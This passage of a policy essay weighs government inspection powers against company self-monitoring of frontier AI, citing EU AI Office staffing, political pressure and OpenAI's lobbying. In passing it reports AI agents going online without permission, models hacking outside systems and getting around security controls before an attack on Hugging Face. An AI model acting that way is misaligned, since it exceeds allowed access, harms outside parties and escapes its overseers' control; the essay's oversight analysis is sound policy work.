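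This is a good argument against writing detailed safety techniques into law, but a much weaker one against a right to see evidence. The EU's access rules don't name a particular test, so officials can change their methods as models change. OpenAI was in the best position to act quickly, but it told Hugging Face that its models were responsible almost eight weeks after its staff first saw agents online without permission.

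Nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so a law that required a particular score could reward the wrong thing for years. A law can instead give officials access now, so that they can collect the evidence they need to write good standards later.

Companies also worry that government access could expose their secrets. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or hack, and a government may be a more tempting target than a small evaluator. European law requires the Commission's experts to keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security, but leaks are still possible. Officials could reduce the risk by working on the developer's machines and copying as little as possible, which would make it hard for companies to justify refusing all access.

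The point about government capacity is harder to answer. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The US centre is even smaller. A government that takes on work it can't do may reassure the public without making anyone safer.

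Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right. Officials can check just some of a company's claims, provided the company can't predict which ones, but they need enough skilled people to do this properly. Congress or the EU could charge developers a fee to pay for the staff.

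Supporters of company-led monitoring also have good reason to fear that legal powers would be misused for political ends. The Trump administration has issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline, and has tried to review American models before UK AISI could test them. Basu called Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. A president with the power to approve models could delay those of a company whose leader had criticised the administration and approve a rival's.

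However, the administration did these things without a licensing law. When officials rely on informal pressure, they don't have to publish criteria or reasons, and the company may be too afraid to complain. Under the EU's rules, the Commission must explain why it wants access to a model, and a company can challenge a fine in court. Any American power to block models should have similar protections and a short deadline for decisions, because winning in court a year later wouldn't help a company that had missed its chance to release a model.

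Politics can also stop officials from using powers they already have. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission may hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic even if it has a strong case.

### The case against relying on companies

A developer that monitors itself has a large financial stake in the result. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A good safety team may find the danger and still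 fail to persuade managers who want to continue.

Companies have a real incentive to prevent harm that people would trace back to them, because accidents hurt them too. OpenAI's break-in led to a lawsuit, a subpoena and the prospect of a European investigation, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The incentive is weaker for harm that nobody would trace, and too weak for a catastrophe, because the company would suffer only a small part of the damage.

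Companies are also selective about the evidence they offer, even when they are being helpful. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, and OpenAI did not disclose what it knew about the German wiki until outside researchers published their findings. Some of this may be innocent, since a company can't always guess what an official needs. Officials could solve that problem by making a formal request. To detect a misleading answer, they would also need access to the underlying records, or an employee willing to talk.

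A serious objection to these powers is that fear of punishment may make companies less candid. Anthropic searched its own records, published what it found, and may now face a formal investigation. Another company might decide not to search, or might ask its lawyers to approve every sentence about an incident. Regulators can reduce this danger by punishing concealment much more harshly than an honestly reported mistake. The Commission can do this because it must consider the nature and gravity of an offence when it sets a fine. If it first fines the company that disclosed the most, other companies will probably disclose less.

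Companies can also rewrite their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Sometimes they should, because a promise made in 2023 may make little sense in 2026. Governments change their rules too, but they usually have to do it in public, and the company under investigation doesn't get to decide. The EU's power to make a company's commitment binding is a useful compromise. The company can propose a commitment it knows is practical, and then can't drop it when a rival releases a better model.

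Competition makes all of these problems worse. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. It also quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as saying that even staff at AI labs "feel powerless to control the pace of change". Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but would lose customers and researchers if it slowed down alone. A law can bind every company in a market at once.

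Inspection delays a developer far less than a pause would, because the developer can keep training while officials read its records and test its models. The usual objection, that foreign rivals will carry on, is therefore strong against a long pause in one country but much weaker against inspections. European rules also apply to any company that sells its models in the EU, wherever it is based.

### When companies ask for rules

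OpenAI now says it wants binding rules. On 9 September it asked Congress for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment, and alignment tests that developers would have to complete before deploying a model. It also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the day before. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states build a national standard that Congress can later adopt.

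Stanciuc is sceptical, observing that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that OpenAI's list suits a company with plenty of resources. A large developer already has lawyers, security engineers and evaluation teams. If the law requires all of these, the large developer may spend little more than before, while a smaller competitor has to hire dozens of people. The large developer can also tell customers that it meets federal standards.

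OpenAI's record gives this suspicion some support. The company once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It later opposed SB 53, and has since asked California to strengthen it. Its views may have changed because the risks did, but they may also have changed with its commercial position.

A rule that a company already meets can still be useful, because it stops the company from lowering its standards later and binds rivals that don't meet it. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from some requirements, as SB 53 does with its heavier duties.

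OpenAI also didn't follow every rule on its list. It proposed requiring prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. If that had already been law, the company would have had to report an embarrassing failure weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Lawmakers should judge each rule by whether it could reveal something the company would rather hide. A rule that makes the company admit an evaluator chosen by someone else could do this, but a rule that only requires a testing protocol might not, because the company could write an easy one. Congress could find out how far OpenAI's support goes by adding government evaluators whom no company can select or dismiss.
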